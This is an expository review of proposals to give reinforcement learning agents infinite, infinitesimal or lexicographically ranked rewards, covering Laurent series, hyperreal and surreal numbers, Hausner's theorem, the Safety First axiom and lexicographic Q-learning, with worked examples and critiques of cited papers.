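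Alexander considers making the finite prizes grow, so that blue press number 2ʲ gives a reward of 1,000,000 × 2ʲ. The next prize then averages about two million per press over the wait for it, and an agent that maximizes the plain sum stays with blue. But with a discount factor of 0.99, this change only postpones the mistake. After press 2,048, the next prize is about four billion, but its discounted value is less than 5. To keep up with the discount, the prizes would have to grow exponentially with the wait. The prize for press 262,144 would need more than 570 digits, and the usual 64-bit floating-point format can't represent numbers with more than 309.

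Alexander replies that this repair writes the correct actions into the reward. That is possible here because the environment is simple enough to understand completely, but it would be intractable in the environments where an AGI would be useful. This seems right. The growing prizes are policy-faithful for one known environment. If someone moves them to presses 1, 10, 100 and so on without changing their sizes, even an agent that doesn't discount ends up on red after the hundred-millionth press. By contrast, the designer can choose ω without knowing the schedule, by judging only that a blue prize outranks any amount of ordinary reward.

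A finite prize is enough if the designer knows how long the agent will run. For an agent that can make at most half a million presses, a prize of a million works as well as an infinite one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a less contrived case, in which a robot earns a bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down or stay on. For a single task, the bonus only has to exceed the largest possible difference in how well the task goes. But if the robot has many tasks, the bonus has to grow with their number, which may have no upper limit.

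Benavoli and colleagues also explain why the designer can't set the bonus to ∞. With an infinite bonus, the total would be ∞ whether the robot's result was good or bad, so the robot would obey but have no reason to do its tasks well. The buttons have the same problem, because pressing blue once and then red forever would have a return of ∞, and so would pressing blue forever.

Rewards therefore need an infinity that still allows arithmetic, with ω + 1 larger than ω and 2ω larger still. Alexander takes ω from the ordinals, but ordinal arithmetic does not suit rewards well. It makes 1 + ω equal to ω, so a red press just before a blue prize would add nothing to the total. There is also no ordinal equal to half of ω, which an agent would need to average ω and 0. Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) likewise rejects the ordinals because they lack too much of the structure of the real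 numbers.

### Laurent series

The most concrete of Alexander's three proposals uses formal Laurent series. These are sums of powers of a symbol ε, such as

5/ε − 2 + 3ε + 4ε².

Each number is a series in powers of ε, where ε is infinitely small, 1/ε is infinite, and 1/ε² is infinitely larger than 1/ε. A series can have infinitely many positive powers of ε but only finitely many negative ones. The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the smallest exponent of ε where their coefficients differ. For example, 0.00001ε⁴ is larger than 999,999ε⁵.

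If a blue prize is worth 1/ε, an agent with three prizes and 200 red presses has 3/ε + 200. That is more than 3/ε + 150 and more than 2/ε + 1,000,000. Adding two series, or multiplying one by a discount factor, takes only ordinary arithmetic on the coefficients. Alexander thinks that giving a surgeon a reward of −1/ε for killing the patient is enough to solve the problem with cancer treatment. The endless series of better and better songs can earn ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, and the best song can earn 1. The rewards in the series then rise by ε each time but never reach the reward of the best song, a combination that Proposition 5 rules out for real numbers.

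Alexander nevertheless argues that Laurent series are too small, using a weaker version of the Archimedean property. The notation x ≪′ y means that some infinite sequence starts at x, rises significantly at every step, and stays significantly below y. For example, ε ≪′ 1, because ε, 2ε, 3ε, … is such a sequence. A structure is semi-Archimedean if, for every infinite sequence x₀ ≪′ x₁ ≪′ x₂ ≪′ … and every y, some xᵢ is significantly greater than y. In such a structure, one infinite sequence of significant rises can stay below some element, but an infinite chain of these sequences must eventually exceed every element.

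Theorem 11 of Alexander's paper states that the Laurent series are semi-Archimedean. The reason is that each climb uses up a level. The sequence ε, 2ε, 3ε, … eventually passes every multiple of ε, so a number above all of it must have its leading term at a higher level, such as 1 or 1/ε. The levels …, ε², ε, 1, 1/ε, 1/ε², … are ordered like the integers, and each series has a highest level. If the levels rise by at least one each time, they eventually pass the highest level of any given y. (Negative numbers cause no trouble, because an endless climb always gets past any given negative number.)

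The strengths of mathematical theories have ceilings of this kind. Let y₁ be the theory above the whole sequence built from Peano arithmetic, and let y₂ be a theory above a second such sequence built from y₁. Continuing in this way gives y₁ ≪′ y₂ ≪′ y₃ ≪′ …, and a further theory z can prove that all of these together are consistent. If the theories yₖ have rewards at higher and higher levels of the Laurent series, no level is left for z.

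This objection depends on the powers of ε being whole numbers. *Informed Deep Hierarchical Classification* (Fiaschi and Cococcioni, 2024) uses a number system that allows any real power of an infinite unit, ω. The powers ω^(1/2), ω^(2/3), ω^(3/4) and so on form an endless series of levels, each infinitely higher than the last, and ω is above them all. Fractional powers can represent any ordering of a list of levels, even an endless one, just as the real numbers could represent any ordering of songs. So the theorem is a good reason to allow fractional powers, but a weak reason to move to much larger number systems.

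### Hyperreal numbers

A hyperreal number is an endless sequence of real numbers, and arithmetic works entry by entry. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … is the number 5. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite number because its entries eventually exceed any constant, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is an infinitely small number.

But it isn't obvious which of the sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … is larger. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2024) explains the answer as an election in which each position in the sequence has a vote. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets of voters are majorities. For any set of voters, exactly one of the set and its complement is a majority. Any set that contains a majority is also a majority, as is the overlap of any two majorities, and no single voter is a majority. If the odd positions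 form a majority, 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 and the other sequence equals 0, and the values are swapped if the even positions do.

Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one concretely. A program that receives hyperreal rewards therefore has no rule for deciding an election like this one. Alexander concludes that this severely limits, and may completely ruin, the practical use of hyperreals as rewards.

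A program can avoid the ultrafilter by counting one sequence as larger than another only if its entries are larger from some point on. *Cheap Non-standard Analysis and Computability* (2018) studies sequences compared this way, for which many ordinary laws of arithmetic still hold. But the two alternating sequences above are neither equal nor ordered under this rule, so an agent that must choose between actions with those values has no basis for choosing.

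Hyperreals can still be useful in proofs. Alexander and Pedersen describe a Garden of Eden in which an agent's total reward is 1 if it never takes a forbidden action, and 0 otherwise. One agent takes the action with probability 0.0001% each turn and another with probability 99.999%. Given infinitely many turns, both will almost certainly take it, so both have an expected total of 0. As hyperreals, their values are the sequences 0.999999ⁿ and 0.00001ⁿ. Both are infinitely small, but the first agent's is larger. Alexander and Pedersen use these numbers to measure the intelligence of agents, not to train them.

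### Surreal numbers

John Conway discovered the surreal numbers while studying games such as Go. They are built in stages, with new numbers filling the gaps between the old ones. The first stage has only 0, the next adds −1 and 1, and the one after that adds −2, −1/2, 1/2 and 2. The simplest number larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, which appears after all the finite stages. Later stages add ω − 1, ω/2 and √ω. The stages continue through all the ordinals and don't require an ultrafilter. The rewards for the theories from Peano arithmetic upward can be 0, 1, 2, …, with ω for y₁, 2ω for y₂, 3ω for y₃ and ω² for z.

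No computer can handle all the surreal numbers, so Alexander proposes keeping only those that appear at computable stages, meaning stages numbered by ordinals that a program can describe. Even then, no program can list the descriptions of all such ordinals, so every agent misses some stages. Alexander infers that an agent can understand an environment only if it understands the ordinal of the stage that the environment's rewards come from. This inference is doubtful, because an environment might give only two rewards from a very late stage, and an agent could learn which is better without understanding the whole stage.

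Alexander considers the surreals the most promising of the three systems for an AGI, but hesitates to call them practical, because all but the simplest surreal numbers require sophisticated symbolic software. Alexander expects Laurent series to be fairly practical for simple environments.

### What an endless sum is worth

An agent maximizes a sum of rewards, but in these number systems even familiar infinite sums need a new definition. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing red forever earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which normally equals 100 because the running totals get as close to 100 as one likes. In the Laurent series, the totals never get infinitely close to 100, because after n presses they still fall short by 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which is not infinitely small. Nor is 100 the least number above all the running totals, since they also stay below 100 − ε.

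Summing the coefficients at each level separately, as ordinary real numbers, avoids this. With discounting, pressing blue forever is then worth about 6.38ω. Without discounting, the coefficient of ω would be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which does not sum to a real number.

*Evaluating the Infinite* proposes defining the sum in such cases as the hyperreal number given by the sequence of running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and we can call the hyperreal number they give H. Then 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2H, and 1 + 2 + 3 + … is H(H + 1)/2. The definition distinguishes many totals that would otherwise all be ∞.

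But it also means that making the blue prize infinite is no longer enough to determine which button is better. Pressing red forever is worth H. If the blue prize is also H, a single prize is worth as much as pressing red forever. If the prize is the square root of H, which is also infinite, the agent should press red forever, because blue gives only about log₂H prizes in H presses, and √H × log₂H is less than H. So the designer again has to decide how large the prize is compared with the length of the task, as with 1,000,000. Under the convention that Bowling and colleagues use for endless policies, blue is better even when the prize is √H, because after any finite number of presses red has earned a finite amount and blue an infinite one.

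Delay causes trouble under both conventions. One agent always presses blue, and another presses red once and then blue forever. After five, six or seven presses, both have collected three prizes, and the second agent is ahead by 1. After eight, the first agent has a fourth prize and is ahead by ω − 1. After nine, the second agent also has four prizes and is ahead by 1 again. This pattern repeats forever, so neither agent stays ahead. With hyperreals, the winner depends on whether the powers of two form a majority in the chosen ultrafilter.

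Forethought gives a similar example, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, which is either −H/2 or H/2 + 1/2 depending on the ultrafilter. Forethought accepts a statement about such a sum as true only if it holds for every ultrafilter, rather than calling the sum undefined or picking one ultrafilter and accepting some arbitrariness. Under this rule, raising one reward in the series by 7 raises the total by exactly 7, but whether the total is positive is indeterminate. An agent that follows this rule may have no best action.

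Most planning algorithms also need the value of a situation to follow from the next reward and the value of what comes after it. *When Can an Infinite-Stream Evaluation Support Dynamic Programming?* (Xu, 2026) shows that giving every endless series of rewards a value does not guarantee this, and that some methods do not even give every series a value. A form of Ramanujan summation, for example, gives finite values to some sums that ordinarily have none. It has a value for 0, 0, 0, … but not for 1, 0, 0, …, so an agent cannot use it to compare two actions that differ only in the present reward.

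Xu considers only real values, but hyperreal totals have a related problem. If pressing red forever has a single value V, then V = 1 + V, because the first press gives a reward of 1 and pressing red forever still follows. No hyperreal number satisfies this equation. The total H avoids the contradiction only because it counts H presses, which leaves H − 1 after the first. The value of facing the buttons then depends on the time as well as the situation.

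Discounting removes this difficulty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a button that gives a reward of 1 every time has value V = 1 + 0.99V, so V = 100. If the reward is ω instead, V = ω + 0.99V, so V = 100ω. In a known environment with finitely many states, a planner could solve equations like these exactly, because that takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### Why an infinite estimate never comes down

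An agent that learns by trial and error cannot solve the equations directly, because it does not know the environment. Many such agents keep an estimate Q of the value of each action and adjust it a little after every reward R:

Q ← (1 − α)Q + αR.

The step size α is a real number between 0 and 1, often small, such as 0.1. In tasks with several states, R also includes the discounted estimate for the next state.

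Suppose the blue button breaks after its first press and gives no reward after that. If its estimate starts at 0, the first press raises it to 0.1ω. Each further press multiplies it by 0.9, so after k more presses it is 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ × ω. After a thousand presses, the coefficient is about 10⁻⁴⁷, but the estimate is still infinite and higher than the red button's estimate of 1. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will press the broken button forever. With a prize of 1,000,000 instead, the estimate would start at 100,000 and fall below 1 after 110 more presses.

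The same holds for any estimate that starts infinite and then receives only finite rewards. After n updates, the estimate is

(1 − α)ⁿ × (the starting estimate) + (a finite number).

With α below 1, the first term is a positive real number times an infinite number, so it stays infinite for every finite n. The usual convergence proofs for learning and planning algorithms rely on errors shrinking by a constant factor until they fall below any given tolerance. Shrinking an infinite error this way never brings it below a finite tolerance.

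The opposite error, a finite estimate of an infinite prize, is corrected in one update. If the estimate is 5 and the true prize is ω, the update gives 4.5 + 0.1ω, which is infinite. But a single false report of an infinite prize does permanent damage, which can also spread, because any action that leads to the overvalued state acquires an infinite estimate too. For the robotic surgeon, a faulty sensor that falsely reports one death could make a safe procedure look infinitely bad, and the robot might never try it again.

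Changing the step size does not help much. With α = 1, the estimate is always just the last reward. If α shrinks so that the estimate is the average of all n rewards so far, a single false ω contributes ω/n to the average, which is infinite for every n.

The designer could also treat any coefficient of ω below one millionth as zero. The agent then gives up on the broken button after 110 presses, just as it did when the prize was 1,000,000. But in Alexander's original environment, this agent also gives up on the working blue button, as it would if the prize were 1,000,000 instead of ω. After press 128, the next prize is 128 presses away, and the coefficient falls below one millionth after 110 of those presses.

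A milder version of the problem arises in planning when ordinary rewards add up to infinite totals. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which covers planning when the exact transition probabilities are unknown, recommends first finding the states with infinite value and removing them from the calculation. This is harder for a learner, which must discover from experience which states those are.

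### Has anyone built such an agent?

No published account, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to describe both the design and the results of an agent that learned from infinite or infinitely small rewards. The closest claim comes from a research group at the University of Pisa. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Numerical Non-standard Calculus*, Fiaschi mentions deep reinforcement learning as an application in which researchers had already tested computation with such numbers. The abstract does not describe the agent, its task or its results. It describes a useful preliminary step, a format for storing these numbers in a fixed amount of computer memory, with rules for cutting off terms that do not fit. Fiaschi's slides list a software library and a dedicated processor among the project's goals.

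Fiaschi and Cococcioni report a working system in a neighboring field. Their neural network classifies images at several levels of detail, for instance first as an animal and then as a cat. In the mathematical version of the task, the error at each finer level counts infinitely less than the error at the level above, so the total is

(coarse error) + η × (finer error) + η² × (finest error),

where η is infinitely small. This analysis led to a network with a mathematical projection in front of each output layer. On three standard image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, the network did about as well as an established design for such tasks, or better. It also had far fewer parameters and needed less training, and nobody had to tune the weights of the different errors. The result shows that infinitely small numbers can guide the design of a learning system. It leaves open how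 an agent would recover from a false infinite reward, because the network learned from labeled images, and its errors at each level were ordinary real numbers.

A 2024/25 student project at Pisa, Namaki and Settimelli's *Non-Standard Reinforcement Learning for Prioritized Multi-Objective Problems*, comes closer to reinforcement learning. It trains agents to land a simulated spacecraft. Avoiding a crash has strict priority over landing well, which has strict priority over saving fuel. Despite the title, the agents receive a list of three ordinary numbers. The project's summary compares the designs of several training methods but gives no scores.

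Computation is a further obstacle. In *Computing Optimal Decision Strategies Using the Infinity Computer*, Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini (2022) studied two-player games with infinite and infinitely small payoffs. Their numerical method found only approximate solutions. Exact symbolic tools worked on very simple games but got stuck on slightly harder ones, so they were of little help for real-time decisions.

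When a task has a fixed number of priority levels, the designer may not need infinite numbers. Fiaschi and Cococcioni cite a theorem that any problem with several goals in strict order of priority is equivalent to maximizing a single weighted sum of those goals, with each weight infinitely smaller than the one before. The equivalence also works in reverse, so a reward like 3/ε + 200 can be replaced by the list (3, 200). *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) already provides algorithms that learn from such lists.

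## A disaster to avoid at any cost: ranked lists of rewards

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines, and its designer regards a collision with a patient as worse than any number of missed deliveries. The robot should minimize the chance of a collision, and consider the number of deliveries only when choosing between equally safe plans. Infinite numbers such as those in the Laurent series could express this, but so can a list of two ordinary numbers, one for safety and one for deliveries.

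These preferences violate continuity. Let A be a day with ten deliveries and no collision, B a day with nine deliveries and no collision, and C a day with a collision. No probability p makes the lottery pA + (1 − p)C as good as B. If p is below 1, the lottery is worse than B because it carries some chance of a collision. If p is 1, the lottery is A, which is better than B.

Whether anyone should have such preferences is a separate question. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) cites a common example in which someone refuses any gamble that could either win them a dollar or get them tortured to death, however good the odds. Many writers consider this refusal at least permissible. But most people will cross a busy road to save a dollar, even though this slightly raises their chance of a terrible death, so the refusal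 may show only that people find it hard to think about very small probabilities.

### Hausner's theorem

In 1954 Melvin Hausner extended expected utility theory to preferences that need not satisfy continuity. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, they still have a utility function whose expected values rank all lotteries, but each utility is a list of numbers. The lists are compared in lexicographic order, which means the larger list is the one with the larger number in the first entry where they differ, whatever the later entries are. So (−0.01, 3) is larger than (−0.02, 500).

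Each entry corresponds to one level of importance. McCarthy and colleagues describe how to find these levels from preferences alone. Suppose outcome x is better than y, and s is better than t. The gap in value between x and y is infinitely larger than the gap between s and t if even a tiny chance of getting x instead of y outweighs an almost certain chance of getting s instead of t. If neither gap is infinitely larger than the other, some finite odds balance them, and they belong to the same level. Within a level, utilities work as von Neumann and Morgenstern described.

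The designer can change the unit and zero point of each entry, as with an ordinary utility, and can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For example, adding 1,000 times the first entry to the second turns (−0.01, 3) into (−0.01, −7). This changes no comparison, because the second entry matters only when two lists have the same first entry, and then both second entries shift by the same amount. So a second entry that subtracts 1,000 deliveries for each collision expresses the same preferences as one that ignores collisions.

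### One disaster and two entries

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries a designer needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a simple condition under which the answer is two. They single out one disastrous outcome, o†, and propose an axiom called Safety First. For all lotteries p and q that cannot end in disaster, and every ε > 0,

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q.

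In other words, the worst safe day is better than the best day with any added chance of a collision. They also assume that continuity holds among safe lotteries and that the designer prefers at least one of them to another.

Together with independence, this axiom also ranks plans that all carry some risk. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of a collision and another has a 2% chance. Independence allows the designer to set aside the 1% chance that both plans share. The designer then compares a day that is certain to be safe with a day that has a 1 in 99 chance of a collision, and under Safety First, the safe day is better. The plan with the lower risk of collision is therefore always better, regardless of deliveries.

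The resulting utility is (0, u′(o)) for a safe outcome o, where u′ is an ordinary utility function, and (−1, 0) for the disaster. A lottery that is safe with probability α, and has expected utility v if it is safe, then has the utility

(α − 1, αv).

Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second entry as the expected utility given safety. Strictly, it is that quantity multiplied by the probability of safety. The difference doesn't change the ranking, because the second entry matters only when comparing lotteries with the same α.

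To get from whole histories to a reward at each step, they use a version of memorylessness that also allows terminal events, after which all futures are equally good. The result is

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where e is an event, τ is what follows, r(e) is a list of rewards, and the matrix Γ(e) takes the place of the discount factor. For a terminal event the matrix is zero. Otherwise it has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it, so that a lower priority can never affect a higher one. An environment with rewards of this kind is a lexicographic MDP.

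In the case of a single disaster, a safe event that does not end the history gives

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)).

The first entry is not discounted, so a distant collision counts as much as an immediate one. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the history is safe. Suppose the robot makes a delivery worth 5 and then faces a 10% chance of a collision, with another delivery worth 4 if it avoids one. Without discounting, the future after the first delivery has a utility of (−0.1, 3.6), and the whole history has a utility of (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 3.6), or (−0.1, 8.1). The formula for lotteries gives the same result with α = 0.9 and v = 9.

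The axioms also imply that the disaster is terminal. Once the robot has hit one patient, all futures are equally good, so it has no reason to avoid hitting another. A designer who cares about the number of collisions can instead put −1 in the first entry for each collision and let the history continue. This is still a lexicographic reward, but it violates Safety First because two collisions are then worse than one, which the axiom treats as the worst outcome.

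### The best policy

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate planning with an agent that has four steps to move between colored states. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 0.1 chance of disaster, and gray states give rewards. From the green state, the best policy gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right and collects the larger total. A route with one risky departure is safe with probability 0.9, while a route with two is safe with probability 0.81, and no reward on the second route can make up for its lower safety.

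In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some policy that takes one fixed action in each state is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this also holds for lexicographic MDPs. The proof goes through the entries in order, keeping only the actions that are best for the first entry, then treating what remains as a smaller MDP for the second, and so on. By contrast, the best policy in a constrained MDP, the subject of the next section, may have to choose actions at random.

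However, the theorem assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ(e) is below 1, and the matrix for a single disaster has a 1 in its top left corner. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover the paper's main example.

The conclusion still holds there if the second entry has a discount below 1. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of a collision that any policy can achieve from state s, and let the robot use only actions that leave m unchanged on average. Then, for every n, the probability of a collision by step n is at most the value of m at the starting state. Any policy built from these actions is therefore as safe as possible, and the robot can choose among such policies by maximizing the expected discounted return from the second entry, as usual.

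This argument works for avoiding something, but not for reaching something. If an agent's first priority is to reach a goal eventually, it could keep choosing actions that leave the goal reachable and never get there.

### How large a penalty would have to be

The obvious alternative is an ordinary scalar reward with a large penalty for the disaster. Suppose a risky act gives a reward of 10 but has a 0.1 chance of causing the disaster, while doing nothing gives 0. With a penalty of M, the act has an expected reward of 10 − 0.1M, so any penalty above 100 deters the agent. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, the penalty must exceed 10 million. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the added risk.

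In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty for disaster ranks the policies that take one fixed action in each state just as the two-entry list does, first by safety and then by reward. There are finitely many such policies. Let G be the largest difference in expected reward between any two of them, and δ the smallest nonzero difference in their probability of disaster. Any penalty above G/δ is large enough.

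No finite penalty is safe in an unknown environment. Whatever penalty M the designer picks, an act could earn a reward of 10 and have a 5/M probability of disaster. The expected penalty is only 5, so the agent takes the risk. Discounting makes this worse because it shrinks the penalty for a distant disaster, just as it shrank the blue button's finite prizes.

Even in a known environment, a finite penalty can fail to enforce a strict priority if the agent has a continuous range of choices. Suppose the delivery robot picks a speed s between 0 and 1, earns a reward of s, and has a collision with probability s². With a penalty of M, its expected reward is s − Ms², which is highest at s = 1/(2M). A penalty of 100 gives a speed of 0.005, and a penalty of 10,000 gives 0.00005. The robot keeps moving under any finite penalty, whereas it would stay parked if avoiding collisions took strict priority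 over speed.

Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, makes a stronger claim against scalar evaluation. When failure is permanent, as in a bankruptcy, the game ends and later payoffs no longer exist. Any number for what comes after failure is therefore an arbitrary addition, Kirk argues, and a sound evaluation has to rank survival before performance whatever the agent's preferences. Kirk presents this as a trilemma, in which no single real-valued evaluation can have all three of these properties:

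- Changing the unit or zero point of the payoffs does not affect the ranking.
- The evaluation varies continuously with the chances of survival and with performance given survival.
- A higher chance of survival always wins, even when the difference is vanishingly small.

Kirk acknowledges ways to avoid this problem. A bounded utility function lacks the first property, some rules lack continuity, and a rule that only requires survival to reach a threshold lacks the third.

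The formal result is weaker than the trilemma suggests. Its proof uses only the third property, and its conclusion, that performance cannot matter when survival chances differ slightly, is nearly the same as that property. The argument that survival must come first has a more serious flaw. One of its conditions requires an agent to be indifferent between two strategies whenever they lead to the same prospects after survival. Taken literally, this condition implies that a 99% chance of survival is no better than a 1% chance, which contradicts the priority Kirk wants to derive.

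The value of failure is not necessarily arbitrary either, because a designer can compare a whole history that ends in bankruptcy with one that does not. Putting survival first is therefore still a preference. Kirk's result about penalties is more useful. If the equilibria of the game approach certain strategies as the penalty for failure grows without limit, those strategies are an equilibrium of the game with survival ranked first.

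### Whether finitely many entries are enough

The preprint of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* states Hausner's theorem with lists of some finite length d, and does the same in its own general theorem about sequences of events. Stated this way, neither theorem holds for all preferences.

One example is an agent that sees only two kinds of event, good and bad. The first event matters infinitely more to it than the second, the second infinitely more than the third, and so on. A history's utility is an endless list with 1 for each good event, −1 for each bad one, and 0 in every place after the history ends. To evaluate a lottery over histories, the agent averages their lists, weighted by probability. It then compares lotteries by comparing these averages lexicographically.

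This agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive and satisfy independence because it compares averages. They also satisfy memorylessness, because adding the same event to the start of two histories adds the same number to the front of both lists and shifts the rest back one place. But no finite list can represent these preferences. With d entries, the difference between a good and a bad first event would have to appear in an earlier entry than the same difference for the second event, and so on, so the entries would run out after d events.

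The recursion for this agent also needs a different kind of matrix from the theorem's. Γ(e) moves every entry one place down the list, so its diagonal entries are zero, but the theorem requires them to be positive.

Hausner's original theorem avoids the problem. Nakamura (2000) writes in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* that Hausner's axioms yield lists that may be infinite, and that Hausner noted that finite lists are enough when the space of lotteries has finitely many dimensions. It does when there are finitely many outcomes, but histories of unlimited length provide infinitely many, even with only two kinds of event. The abstract of the 2025 NeurIPS paper by Shakerinava and colleagues describes Hausner's utilities as vectors of "arbitrary dimension", which leaves room for infinite lists.

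Priorities can be ordered in more complicated ways than an endless list. McCarthy and colleagues prove that every possible ordering of priorities occurs for some preferences that satisfy the three axioms, including orderings in which there is always another priority between any two. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, considers lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes and represents preferences over them with lists that can continue after infinitely many entries.

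Nakamura also gives an exact condition for a list of at most n entries. The condition is that no descending series of outcomes has n + 1 successive gaps in value that are each infinitely larger than the next. With n = 1, this amounts to continuity.

The error has little effect on the paper's practical claims. If the discount factor is constant and there are finitely many kinds of event, every history's utility is a weighted sum of finitely many rewards, so a finite list is enough. The theorem about a single disaster is also unaffected, because its two entries follow directly from Safety First.

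### Learning from ranked rewards

In 1998, Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári proposed an early learning algorithm for ranked rewards. It gives every reward except the last a threshold and treats all values above the threshold as equal, according to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024). In 2015, Kyle Wray and colleagues instead used slack, an allowed loss compared with the best achievable value. For example, a threshold could require a trip to take no more than 30 minutes, while slack could allow it to take up to 20% longer than the fastest route.

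*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* combines slack with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent keeps separate estimates for each reward. To choose an action, it finds the highest estimate for the first reward and discards every action whose estimate is more than a tolerance τ below it. It repeats this with the second reward among the remaining actions, and so on down the list. When it updates its estimates for a lower reward, it assumes that its future actions will also pass the tests for the higher ones.

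The tolerance is necessary because estimates almost never tie exactly. Suppose two corridors each have a 1% chance of a collision per trip, and the robot has made 10,000 simulated trips down each. It has seen about 100 collisions in each corridor, but the two counts have only about a 3% chance of being equal. When they differ, a robot with no tolerance takes the corridor that happened to have fewer collisions, even if the other allows far more deliveries. More data makes exact ties even rarer, with a probability of about 0.3% after a million trips down each corridor.

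A good tolerance is larger than the noise in the agent's value estimates and smaller than any real difference that matters. The paper's convergence theorem requires a positive tolerance below the smallest gap in value between any two actions. Taken literally, this rules out exact ties, where the second reward should decide, so the relevant gap is presumably the smallest nonzero one. The designer does not usually know that gap in advance. Shrinking the tolerance to zero quickly does not solve the problem, because the agent might then permanently exclude an equally good action while its estimates are still noisy.

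Small tolerances can also add up. The paper proves that, in the long run, the policy's loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.005, this bound is 0.5, while an immediate and certain collision reduces that reward by 1. The second reward has a similar guarantee, but later ones have none.

An agent with slack no longer has the preferences described in Hausner's theorem. Suppose it accepts up to 0.5 percentage points more collision risk than the safest available plan, and then picks the plan with the most deliveries. Three plans have risks of 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, and the riskier plans make more deliveries. If only the last two are available, both are within the slack, so the agent picks the 1.8% plan. If the 1% plan is also available, the 1.8% plan is too risky, so the agent picks the 1.4% plan. Adding a plan that the agent doesn't choose has reversed its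 choice between the other two, and no list of utilities can reproduce that.

The experiments in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gave the algorithms one cost to minimize first and one reward to maximize second, with ten runs for each algorithm and environment. The three environments had rather different results:

- In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The lexicographic version of deep Q-learning, with a slack of 0.1% of the best value, learned a fairly safe policy and earned about as much reward as standard algorithms that ignored the cost.
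- In GridNav, the agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and a random push moves it in 10% of steps. With a slack of 5%, the same algorithm was the safest of those tested but earned no reward at all. Two other lexicographic algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, were less safe but earned the most reward.
- In Intersection, a car crosses dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the algorithms still learned to earn more reward.

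The paper describes the result in Intersection as failing gracefully, because the agents made progress on the second objective when the first was too hard. When the first objective is to avoid a disaster, this seems like the wrong way to fail. A car that cannot work out how to avoid collisions should not treat all its options as equally safe and concentrate on arriving. The algorithms also do not guarantee safety during training, and an agent that learns about disasters by trial and error has to cause some, at least in simulation.

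Tercan and Prabhu found a different problem with thresholds. In their maze, the first priority is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. With discounting, if the designer sets the threshold at the full reward for reaching the goal, only the last step before the goal meets it. Everywhere else, the agent selects actions only to improve its first objective, so it ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal within reach meets the threshold, so the agent has no incentive to go there.

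Their own method adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective still below its threshold, and it changes the direction of each adjustment to protect the more important ones. When avoiding bad tiles was ranked first, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes, compared with only 4 of 10 when reaching the goal was ranked first.

*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total reward that an agent loses while it learns in environments with a particular linear structure. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. For the i-th priority, the bound also includes the factor 1 + λ + … + λⁱ⁻¹, where λ measures how strongly the objectives conflict. With λ = 2, this factor is 1 for the first priority,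 3 for the second and 7 for the third.

### How often the second entry decides

A serious objection to ranked rewards is that the lower entries, which only break ties, may almost never matter. If small changes in behavior slightly change the probability of disaster, exact ties are rare even when the agent knows every probability exactly. In that case, the delivery robot choosing its speed will park, since any movement adds some risk. If parking also carries some risk, the robot will use all its time and electricity to reduce a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision by a tenth. Something similar may explain why the safest agent in GridNav earned nothing, since random pushes make any trip near an unsafe square risky.

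One reply is that many tasks do have exact ties. In a maze where every move works as intended, many routes are certain to avoid all the bad tiles, and the agent can choose the shortest of them. Ties are also common when the first priority is to complete a task and the second is to do it quickly. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest another use, where the first priority is to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. If the designer's model includes no way to escape through ordinary work, all ordinary work counts as equally safe.

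But such ties often come from the model rather than the world. A real sandbox may have flaws, and some kinds of work may be slightly more likely to expose them. A designer who leaves these differences out of the model is treating them as too small to matter. This is reasonable, but it has the same effect as slack, and a more detailed model would undo it.

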